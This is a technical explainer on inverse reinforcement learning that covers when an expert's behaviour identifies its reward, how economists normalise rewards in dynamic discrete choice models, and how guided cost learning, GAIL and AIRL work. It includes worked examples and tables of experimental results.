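All this applies to an expert who acts forever. Such an expert always has infinitely many steps left, so its policy never changes. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the policy changes as time runs out, and those changes give extra information about the reward. On the last step, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward.

In the two-state world, an agent with the first reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.8 even on its last step. An agent with the second reward stays there with probability above 0.999, because it no longer has time to benefit from moving. The action probabilities on the last step therefore show the difference between the two actions' rewards in each state. Those on the step before show how much better it is to start the last step in state 1 than in state 0. Together, these differences identify all four rewards up to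 a constant.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) establishes general conditions for recovering the reward from an expert's behaviour in one environment. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, the reward does not change over time, and actions have deterministic outcomes. A path's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so comparing how often the expert takes two paths from the same starting point gives the difference between their totals. Each total is the sum of the rewards along the path, so every path supplies one equation. The reward can be identified, apart from a constant, if these equations have only one solution up to that constant.

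Whether an expert's behaviour in one environment reveals the reward depends on the lengths of the environment's loops. Suppose the agent can eventually get from any state and action to any other. Kim and colleagues prove that the expert's behaviour over a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. This condition fails for an agent that has to move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard on every step. Each move changes the colour of the square, so every loop has an even length. If we add 5 to the reward of every white square, all paths of the same length from the same starting square gain the same amount, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change however long we watch.

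A single state where the agent can stay is enough to break this pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design a maze where the mouse can stand still.

The result can fail when outcomes are random. Kim and colleagues describe a world where every action leads to a random state, with all states equally likely. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but the expert's actions don't affect its chance of getting there, so it chooses them at random, just as it would if all rewards were equal. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random outcomes when the expert has enough control. For example, it is enough that each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states, and that the loops meet the same kind of condition as before. They also require the observer to know any reward given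 at the end.

A finite horizon therefore provides information about the reward, but only if the expert plans with the deadline in mind, the observer knows how many steps remain, and the reward stays the same throughout. If the reward can change from one step to the next, the expert's behaviour again leaves one number per state undetermined at every step.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study this harder case and narrow the choice by assuming that the reward is simple. In one version, they look for the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finding the longest stretch of time that one unchanging reward can explain, and repeats this until it reaches the beginning. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. In the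 other version, they assume that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, which the algorithm has to discover. This means finding a table of rewards with the lowest possible rank, a hard problem that they replace with an easier approximation.

In several grid worlds, the rewards that Shehab and colleagues recovered were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. This is encouraging for tasks where the true reward changes only a few times. But their proof guarantees only that the recovered reward has the fewest changes, and the true reward may have more. If an expert's goals shift often, a simpler reward could still explain its behaviour, and the algorithm would then return the simpler one.

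### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists have faced the same problem since the 1980s in dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person or firm chooses one of several actions in each period. The payoff from each action includes a random shock that the decision-maker sees but the researcher doesn't, so the choices look random to the researcher. If the shocks follow a standard type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1.

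In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to calculate the differences between actions' values from choice probabilities. With these shocks, the difference is again the log-odds of the choice. In state 0 of the example, every reward that fits must make switching worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying. The probabilities do not determine how much of the 1.39 comes from the immediate reward and how much from the future.

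The usual remedy is normalisation, which means fixing the reward of one action in every state in advance, often at zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that the data then determine the rewards of all the other actions. They also show that any other set of restrictions that singles out one reward is equivalent to fixing one action's rewards at some particular values. (Restricting the reward to depend only on the state, as adversarial IRL often does, is one way to narrow the choice.)

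The reward we recover depends heavily on which action's reward we set to zero. In the two-state world, if we set the reward for staying to zero, switching has a reward of 13.86 in state 0 and −13.86 in state 1. If we set the reward for switching to zero instead, staying has a reward of −0.73 in state 0 and 0.73 in state 1. Both rewards fit the data equally well, but a reader might conclude from the first that the expert enjoys switching to state 1, and from the second that it enjoys being there.

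John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance uses such restrictions. In each period the decision-maker either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it, depending on the mileage. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that running a bus with a new engine costs nothing. This is enough to identify the remaining costs. The assumptions may be reasonable, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that replacement costs could in principle vary with mileage, for instance because the old engine's resale value does.

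### Which predictions survive

An arbitrary normalisation does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Economists call a prediction about changed circumstances a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive a general test for whether the data identify a given counterfactual. The test requires only the transition probabilities and a precise description of the change.

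| Change to the expert's situation | Do all rewards that fit give the same prediction? |
|---|---|
| Add known amounts to the rewards | Yes |
| Multiply all rewards by the same number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states as they are | Yes |
| Multiply the rewards of some actions but not others | No |
| Give one group of people another group's rewards | Only in special cases |
| Change the dynamics | Generally no |

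The formula from Theorem 1 explains the pattern, because the rewards that fit differ only in their v terms, which cancel along every path. The v terms still cancel after a known amount is added to each reward. For example, a bonus of 1 for staying in state 0 makes the agent stay there about 49% of the time, up from 20%, under both rewards in the table. Removing an action only removes some of the paths, so the terms still cancel along the rest.

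Multiplying the reward for one action also multiplies its v terms, which then no longer match those of the other actions. If someone halves the reward for switching in both states, an agent with the first reward will switch out of state 1 about 34% of the time, up from 20%, while an agent with the second will do so only 18% of the time. The direction of the change depends on the choice of v because the first reward for switching is negative, so halving it encourages the agent to switch, while the second gives a large positive reward for switching out of state 1.

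Kalouptsidi and colleagues found similar reversals in economic models. In a simulated market, firms pay to enter, pay fixed costs while they operate, and receive a scrap value when they leave. Choices alone can't identify all three, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. If they set the fixed costs to zero, firms look more profitable than they are, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be higher to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. The estimated model then greatly overstates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, because it predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. If researchers set the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry costs can be too low or even negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy can be in the wrong direction.

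Their second case uses real data on American farmland. An earlier model by Scott, one of the three, had normalised some of the costs of switching between crops and other land uses to zero. The team added data on land prices, which gave them a separate measure of the value of being in each state in the model, and the new data contradicted those zeros. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but different responses to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a tax on fertiliser. As in the first case, even the direction of the response differed.

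These results weaken the main hope behind IRL, because observing an expert in a single environment is generally not enough to predict behaviour after the dynamics change. Further assumptions can help if they are correct. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most of the published predictions about changes in how markets fluctuate are identified, given the assumptions those studies made about the form of the payoffs. They also find that behaviour is easier to predict than welfare, meaning how much better or worse off the decision-maker would be. Rewards that fit the data can all predict the same behaviour and still imply different gains for the decision-maker.

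### Transferring a normalised reward

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept a normalisation and ask how best to use the resulting reward in a new environment. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the expert's environment (the source), then treat it as fixed while finding a policy for the new one (the target). Any error left over from fitting the source then carries over into the target's reward. They instead solve the equations for both environments as a single problem, so that the source estimate can adjust while the algorithm fits the target. They prove that this removes the main effect of the leftover fitting error. It doesn't remove errors in the estimated dynamics, and with unlimited data both approaches give the same answer.

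Hao and colleagues tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, discount factor and temperature. They normalised the reward by fixing its value for giving no treatment. The results below use 2,500 recorded episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target, and are averaged over 10 datasets with 10 training runs on each.

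| | Temperature 0.05 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values, two-step | 83.38 | 72.77 | 22.60 |
| Squared error in state values, joint | 6.74 | 6.33 | 2.87 |
| Value lost by the policy, two-step | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Value lost by the policy, joint | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

The joint method cut the error in the estimated values by about 87 to 92%, but the resulting policies were only 1 to 4% closer to the best one. This can happen because a policy depends on the differences between the values of the actions in a state, so an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change the policy. For the same reason, a good policy doesn't always require an accurate reward. At the lowest temperature, a variant of the joint method had a squared reward error of 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the two-step method, yet its policy lost slightly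 less value than the two-step method's.

The experiment shows that joint estimation is worth using when demonstrations are scarce, particularly if someone needs the values themselves. Hao and colleagues state that their work concerns what happens after one has chosen a reward from those that fit the demonstrations, so it does not address the ambiguity among those rewards. If the true reward of giving no treatment differs from the assumed one, both methods will converge on a policy for the wrong reward, however much data they have.

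### Choosing with the whole set in mind

Another response is to keep all the rewards that fit, known as the feasible set, and choose a policy or prediction that does reasonably well across them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods, including guided cost learning, pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one. They propose minimising the worst case instead. Their approach starts with a loss for the task at hand, such as the value a policy loses in a new environment. For each possible choice, it finds the reward in the feasible set that makes the loss largest, then selects the choice whose largest loss is smallest.

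The remaining worst-case loss measures how far the data fall short of what the task requires. If it is too high, one needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli also show that when the task is to output a reward, the most robust one may lie outside the feasible set, much as the centre of a ring lies outside the ring. The best compromise may therefore be a reward that does not itself explain the expert's behaviour.

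In a small experiment with this method, Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the objects she passes at 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The algorithm doesn't know these values. It has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, using six pieces of evidence, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons. The true difference is 0.39, but among the rewards consistent with the evidence it ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the evidence doesn't show which way Alice would rather steer. A method that returned a single reward would have hidden this uncertainty.

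In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe choosing a policy for a new environment by planning for the worst case as potentially too cautious and generally hard to compute. The feasible set is also unbounded, because v can be arbitrarily large, so the worst case is infinitely bad unless one restricts the set, and the restriction affects the answer. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the policy that does best on average across a bounded part of the set. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so this policy is the optimal policy for the average reward. They derive a formula for the average reward and an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations.

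The difficulty is deciding how much weight each reward should get. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely still makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the expert. Their own weighting favours no policy in advance. This is a sensible choice when nothing else is known, but it gives no guarantee for any particular expert, whose true reward may be far from the average.

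The two-state world shows how averaging can go wrong, even with a simpler weighting than theirs. If v is 0 in state 0 and equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10 in state 1, the v terms average out to zero. This leaves the reward for v = (0, 0), which is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. A soft-optimal agent with that reward repeats the expert's choices even if the actions' effects change, so after the swap it behaves exactly like a copied policy.

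## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning work?

Each reward update in maximum-entropy IRL compares the expert's behaviour with that of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Recomputing that policy for every update takes too much computation in large environments, and is impossible when the dynamics are unknown. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) replaces this step with a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a policy in training. It builds on three papers from 2016.

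### Sampling instead of planning

In the maximum-entropy model, a path τ with total reward R(τ) has probability exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Z is the part that is hard to compute. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate it from M sampled paths:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ_j)) / q(τ_j),

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces path τ. (They write everything in terms of costs, which are negative rewards.) Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the sampler takes some paths more often than others.

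In the earlier example of three roads of one, two and three miles, a reward of −0.5 per mile gives exp(R) values of 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, so Z is 1.20. If the sampler takes each road a third of the time, the three possible samples give estimates of Z of 1.82, 1.10 and 0.67, which average 1.20. If it instead takes the one-mile road only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the estimate is still right on average, but 37% of batches of 100 samples miss the best road, and those batches give an estimate of about 0.6.

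The ideal sampler takes each path in proportion to exp(R), because each sample then gives an estimate of exactly Z. When each action has a certain outcome, that sampler is the soft-optimal policy, which the algorithm was designed to avoid computing. Guided cost learning therefore improves the policy and the reward together. In each round, it runs the current policy, adds the new paths to those from earlier rounds, updates the reward on all of them, and then improves the policy by a limited step.

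Finn and colleagues modified the method to work with neural networks. With small batches, the algorithm could often raise the reward of the expert's paths without limit, so they added those paths to the samples. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly along a path or failed to rise as a demonstration went on. The second penalty suits only tasks in which the expert makes steady progress towards a goal, such as putting a plate in a rack.

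In Finn and colleagues' 2016 experiments, people guided the arm of a PR2 robot through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack with a 100% success rate, and a new policy trained on the learned cost did equally well. In a second task, pouring almonds into a cup, the robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when the algorithm kept learning the cost while training a policy for each new cup position. The success rate was only 34% when the algorithm kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new policy on it. They concluded that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is enough for imitation, but it doesn't provide the reusable reward that IRL is supposed to recover.

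### From sampling to classification

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two models trained against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. If real and generated samples are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p and q are the sample's probabilities under the real data and the generator.

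Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, show that guided cost learning is a GAN of a particular kind. The expert's paths are the real data and the policy is the generator. In most GANs nobody can calculate q, so the discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. A policy's action probabilities are known, which means that the discriminator only has to learn p. If we give p its maximum-entropy form, the discriminator is

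D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / (exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ)).

They prove that the discriminator's classification error (its log-loss) is lowest when Z equals its sampling estimate. At that value, the gradient of the error with respect to the reward's parameters is the same as the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL. The policy's objective is still expected reward plus entropy. Training the discriminator is therefore a way to learn a reward.

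Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at a similar algorithm by questioning whether an imitator needs a reward at all. They proved that if one fits a reward by maximum causal entropy, with no restriction on its form, and then trains a policy on it, the policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does (with later steps discounted). An imitator could therefore match these frequencies directly. Exact matching works poorly with limited data, though, because it would forbid everything the expert happened not to do in the recordings. Their method, GAIL, instead minimises the difference between the two sets of frequencies, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which it estimates with a discriminator.

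GAIL's discriminator classifies single state-action pairs as coming from the expert or from the learner, which is the policy in training. Its optimal output for a pair is the expert's frequency for that pair divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's frequencies. (Ho and Ermon's version outputs the probability that the pair came from the learner, which is 1 minus this.) GAIL alternates between training the discriminator and changing the policy so that its behaviour looks more like the expert's.

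Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, and it did better than the methods they compared it with on almost all the harder ones. On the hardest, a humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried, while a policy trained only to predict the expert's actions never got above 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

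However, GAIL leaves no useful reward when it succeeds. Once the learner's frequencies match the expert's, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, and a constant reward makes all policies equally good. Stopping training earlier does not help much, because the output then depends on the learner's policy at that point as well as on the expert. Finn and colleagues explain that GAIL's discriminator does not use the policy's known probabilities, so the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and we cannot recover it.

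### The AIRL discriminator

In AIRL, Fu and colleagues combine GAIL's single steps with the known policy probabilities. Their discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the learner's current probability of taking action a in state s and f is a function to learn, usually a neural network. The algorithm calculates π from the policy and inserts it, so training the discriminator changes only f.

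Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning classifies single steps because whole paths are too easy to classify. Suppose the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at every step, while the learner chooses each with equal probability. One choice is weak evidence of who made it, but after 100 choices, a typical expert path is over 200 million times as likely to have come from the expert as from the learner. A discriminator that classifies whole paths is then almost always certain, and it gives the policy only one number for 100 actions. Fu and colleagues implemented this path-based method, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that its discriminator easily overfitted and gave the policy a poor training signal.

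*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains how to get from paths to steps. Write the expert's path probability as the product of the dynamics along the path and exp(Σ f), up to a constant. The learner's path probability is the product of the same dynamics and its action probabilities. In the ratio of the two, the dynamics cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is

Σ (f(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t)) + constant.

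Each step contributes f − log π, which AIRL uses as the log-odds of a classifier for single steps. This gives the formula for D above. According to the lecture note, this is a useful substitute rather than an exact reduction, because a true classifier for single steps would have to account for all the ways a path can reach each step. Because the dynamics terms cancel, AIRL does not need to know the dynamics and only needs to be able to run the policy.

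### The training loop

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the expert's recorded paths, and start with an untrained policy and discriminator.
2. Run the current policy to collect the learner's paths.
3. Train the discriminator to classify individual steps from the two sets, by adjusting f so that D is high for the expert's steps and low for the learner's.
4. Give each of the learner's steps a reward of log D − log(1 − D).
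5. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.
6. Return to step 2.

Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for step 5 in their continuous tasks. TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy, so a misleading signal from a half-trained discriminator does less damage.

The reward in step 4 simplifies. Since 1 − D = π / (exp(f) + π), the two denominators cancel and

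log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The average of −log π over the learner's own behaviour is the policy's entropy. Training the policy therefore maximises expected f plus an entropy bonus, which is the soft-optimal objective with f as the reward and a temperature of 1. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient in step 3 has the form of the maximum-causal-entropy gradient, estimated by sampling. The two gradients are equal only when the policy is already soft-optimal for the current f, so the reward update is an approximation until then.

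If training succeeds, the learner ends up with the expert's policy, π_E, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But here an output of 0.5 means that exp(f) equals the policy's probability, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

When training converges, f equals the soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), if the expert is soft-optimal at temperature 1. AIRL's discriminator still contains f at that point, whereas GAIL's discriminator no longer contains any information about the reward.

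### One state, step by step

Suppose the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2 in some state, and the learner starts by choosing each with probability 0.5. Assume for now that the expert and learner visit the state equally often. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 for action 1 and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 for action 2. The learner's signals are log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92, so the learner shifts towards action 1.

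| Learner's probabilities | Discriminator outputs | Signals | Learner's average signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.62 and 0.29 | 0.47 and −0.92 | −0.22 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.53 and 0.40 | 0.13 and −0.41 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 and 0.67 | −0.12 and 0.69 | −0.04 |

If the learner overshoots, as in the last row, the signs reverse and push it back. The average signal is minus the KL divergence of the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so it is highest, at zero, when the learner matches the expert. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) classes AIRL as a method that minimises this divergence.

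The outputs and signals change from row to row, but f stays at log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for action 1 and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for action 2, because the formula for D already accounts for the learner's probabilities.

This result depends on our assumption that the expert and the learner visit the state equally often. If the expert visited it twice as often, being in that state would itself be evidence that a step was the expert's. The best f would then be higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69 for both actions, and the extra reward would draw the learner towards the state. So f also contains a correction for how often the learner visits each state, and because this disappears only when the visits match, an f from an unfinished run depends on the learner as well as the expert.

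The example also shows why the expert must be stochastic, a requirement stated in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the documentation for imitation's open-source version of the algorithm. If the expert never took action 2, the best f for that action would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

### Why the advantage is a poor reward elsewhere

We could now take f as the learned reward, which is valid because the expert's policy is soft-optimal for it in the training environment. However, the same policy is also soft-optimal for f in every other environment, which is a problem if the reward is meant to generalise.

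Under this reward, every state has a soft value of 0 whatever the dynamics are, so the soft-optimal policy is always π_E. If the dynamics change so that action 1 leads off a cliff, an agent with this reward still chooses action 1 with probability 0.8.

Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it measures each action against what was best in the training environment. According to the lecture note, it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities. With f alone, AIRL is a practical way to imitate an expert in large environments with unknown dynamics, but it gets no closer to the expert's reward than a good copy of the policy would.

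### Splitting f into a reward and a value

Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the form of f. They build it from two functions, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The last two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. The idea is that g will learn the reward, and h will learn whatever makes an action attractive only because of where it leads. After training, we keep g and discard h.

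The reason this might work lies in the advantage itself. When outcomes are certain and the expert's reward r depends only on the state, the soft advantage is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

This expression for the advantage has the same form as f, with r in place of g and the soft value function V in place of h. If f converges to the advantage, then one solution is g = r and h = V.

The two-state world from the last section shows how it works. The expert switches out of state 0 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 1 with probability 0.8, and γ is 0.9. An unrestricted f would converge to the logarithms of these probabilities. With the split, one solution is g = −1.61 in state 0 and −0.07 in state 1, with h = 0 in state 0 and 1.54 in state 1:

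| Move | g(s) | γh(s′) − h(s) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, stay | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| State 0, switch | −1.61 | 1.39 | −0.22 |
| State 1, stay | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| State 1, switch | −0.07 | −1.54 | −1.61 |

All other solutions differ from this one only by a constant added to g and a constant added to h. According to g, being in state 1 is worth 1.54 more than being in state 0, and the choice of action has no value of its own. If we swap the effects of the two actions, an agent trained on the unrestricted f still chooses "switch" 80% of the time in state 0, which now leaves it there. An agent trained on g chooses "stay" 80% of the time and reaches state 1 as often as the expert did. (The split f would also work here, because it depends on the next state and not on the name of the action, but its shaping terms cancel only while the discount factor stays the same.)

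Separating g from h requires g to depend only on the state. If g could also depend on the action, then g = log π_E and h = 0 would fit equally well, as would infinitely many other pairs. Training the discriminator could not distinguish between these pairs, because it uses only the sum f = g + γh(s′) − h(s). The separation also requires certain conditions on the environment and the expert's true reward, and training does not check whether they hold. When outcomes are random, for example, γh(s′) − h(s) depends on which next state happened to occur, so f is only a noisy estimate of the advantage.

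In their continuous tasks, Fu and colleagues made the reward g a linear function of its inputs and h a neural network with two layers. A linear g can absorb little shaping, which may help keep g and h separate, but it cannot represent a more complicated preference.

The `imitation` library trains the policy on the full f, whose shaping can make learning easier, and returns the unshaped reward for training new policies.

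### Rewards that fit only the latest policy

AIRL shares a weakness with guided cost learning. The discriminator learns from the expert's steps and the learner's, so training does little to keep it accurate about behaviour that neither shows any more. Suppose a simulated robot often falls over early in training, and f becomes low for falling. Once the robot rarely falls, the new data contain almost no falls, and further updates can raise f for falling without increasing classification error. A new robot trained from scratch on the final reward will fall often at first, and the reward may no longer discourage falling.

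Fu and colleagues describe this as the reward "forgetting" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which they say makes rewards from the end of training hard to optimise from scratch. To address this, they train the discriminator on the learner's steps from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. They claim only that this reduces the problem somewhat. In a long run, 20 rounds may not reach back to the early mistakes.

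### How well AIRL imitates

In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested how well AIRL performs on the task it trains on, without any transfer. They compared it with GAIL and the path-based GAN-GCL on four simulated control tasks, giving each method 50 demonstrations from an expert trained on the true reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
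|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL imitated the expert about equally well. GAIL did better on Ant, a four-legged robot, and AIRL did better on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, but with only five runs, neither lead is strong evidence that one method is better. Fu and colleagues took the result as evidence against the belief that learning a reward is a less efficient way to imitate an expert. It shows that AIRL can learn a reward without imitating noticeably worse on these tasks.

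The scores in the main AIRL row, though, come from a g that could depend on the action, which leaves the split between reward and shaping ambiguous. The state-only version, designed to transfer, did worse on all four tasks. The difference was small on Pendulum and Swimmer. On Half-Cheetah, the state-only version closed about two-thirds of the gap between the random policy and the expert, while the unrestricted version slightly outperformed the expert. None of these scores measures transfer, and Fu and colleagues compare the exercise to "testing on the training set".

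In a much larger study from Google, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents on ten control tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. Including log π in the discriminator significantly reduced performance, and ordinary neural-network discriminators performed at least as well as AIRL's special form. Since f remains informative at the end of training only because the discriminator includes log π, anyone who wants a reward from this method may have to accept somewhat worse imitation.

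In the same study, AIRL's signal for the policy, log D − log(1 − D), did well when the expert was a trained program, but GAIL's original signal, −log(1 − D), did better when the expert was a person. Orsini and colleagues concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. This is a reason for caution about the 2017 results, because their experts were all programs.

They also found that some good scores have little to do with imitation. GAIL's signal is always positive, so the learner gains by making an episode last longer. In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over, that alone teaches it to stay upright. AIRL's signal can be positive or negative, so it has no built-in bias towards longer episodes, but an episode's length can still reveal information about the true reward. The imitation library therefore rejects episodes of varying length unless the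 user overrides the check.

### Does training converge?

According to the lecture note, the argument that f becomes the advantage holds only if the learner has already matched the expert and the discriminator is flexible enough to represent the best classifier. Fu and colleagues did not prove that alternating updates to two neural networks produces this match. Five years later, *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) presented a different algorithm, which it described as the first for IRL with non-linear rewards to have a bound on the error after a given number of updates.

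Some theory explains why a discriminator suits this task. Economists often fit a model by simulating it and matching chosen statistics of the simulated data to the real data, much as the 2008 method matches chosen features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with enough data, fitting a model against a logistic discriminator amounts to doing this with the best choice and weighting of statistics. The discriminator finds the features on which the expert and the learner differ, so nobody has to select them by hand. This helps explain how adversarial methods cope with large problems.

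*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most recent result on speed. Its algorithm also alternates between updating a reward and a policy, but it penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. (If the reference policy is uniform, this is the usual entropy bonus.) The learner runs one new episode per round and favours actions whose value is still uncertain. After K episodes and with N expert demonstrations, the error is at most proportional to 1/K + 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes roughly twice as many of each. Without the penalties, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations if the expert acts randomly.

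This suggests that entropy bonuses like AIRL's do more than stabilise training, but the guarantee does not cover AIRL, which has neither the penalty on rewards nor the systematic exploration. The error in the theorem measures how far the policy and the reward are from the solution of the penalised game, and Zhou and colleagues note that the same rates do not automatically apply to imitation without the penalties. A small error also does not mean that the reward is close to the expert's, because the theorem does not require the game's solution to contain the true reward.

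## When does the adversarial method recover the true reward?

In the two-state world, splitting AIRL's function f into a reward g and a shaping term h left only one solution, up to constants. Fu and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy matches that of the true reward under all of them. They prove (Theorem 5.1) that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it and the true reward both depend only on the state, the two produce the same soft-optimal policy in the training environment, and the dynamics there are "decomposable". A companion theorem applies this to AIRL. If transitions are deterministic and training finds the best possible f, then g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, each up to a constant.

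The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

### Why links settle the reward

Suppose that outcomes are certain and that two state-only rewards, r and r′, lead to the same soft-optimal policy. They can differ only by shaping, so for every possible move from s to s′,

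r′(s) − r(s) = γu(s′) − u(s),

where u(s) is the soft value of s under r minus its soft value under r′. The left side depends only on s, so the right side has to be the same whichever action the agent takes. This means that u has the same value in all the states the agent can reach from s in one step. Any two linked states therefore have the same u, and if all states are linked, u is a constant c. The two rewards then differ by (γ − 1)c in every state, which has no effect on behaviour.

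In the two-state world, the expert can stay or switch, takes the action that leads to state 1 80% of the time, and discounts at 0.9. Its behaviour alone left the soft values v(0) and v(1) free, because every pair of values corresponds to a reward that fits. A state-only reward has to be the same for staying and switching. In state 0, this requires

log 0.2 − 0.9v(0) + v(0) = log 0.8 − 0.9v(1) + v(0),

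so v(1) − v(0) = log 4 / 0.9 ≈ 1.54. The expert's choices in state 1 lead to the same equation. The states' rewards then also differ by 1.54, which matches the g found earlier.

Theorem 5.2, the converse, states that a learned reward can be disentangled with respect to all dynamics only if it is state-only. Fu and colleagues prove it with a small world much like the earlier one, where left and right swapped destinations and a reward attached to the actions sent the agent the wrong way. More generally, in a world where no action has any effect, an agent with a state-only reward chooses at random, so an equivalent reward cannot favour one action over another.

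However, the theorem is too broad as stated, because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. Gleave and Toyer prove that potential shaping preserves the soft-optimal policy under all dynamics as long as the reward takes the next state as an input, so a reward can be disentangled without being state-only. Using a state-only reward is one way to get a reward that transfers to new dynamics, and such a reward also has the advantage of transferring to a new discount factor.

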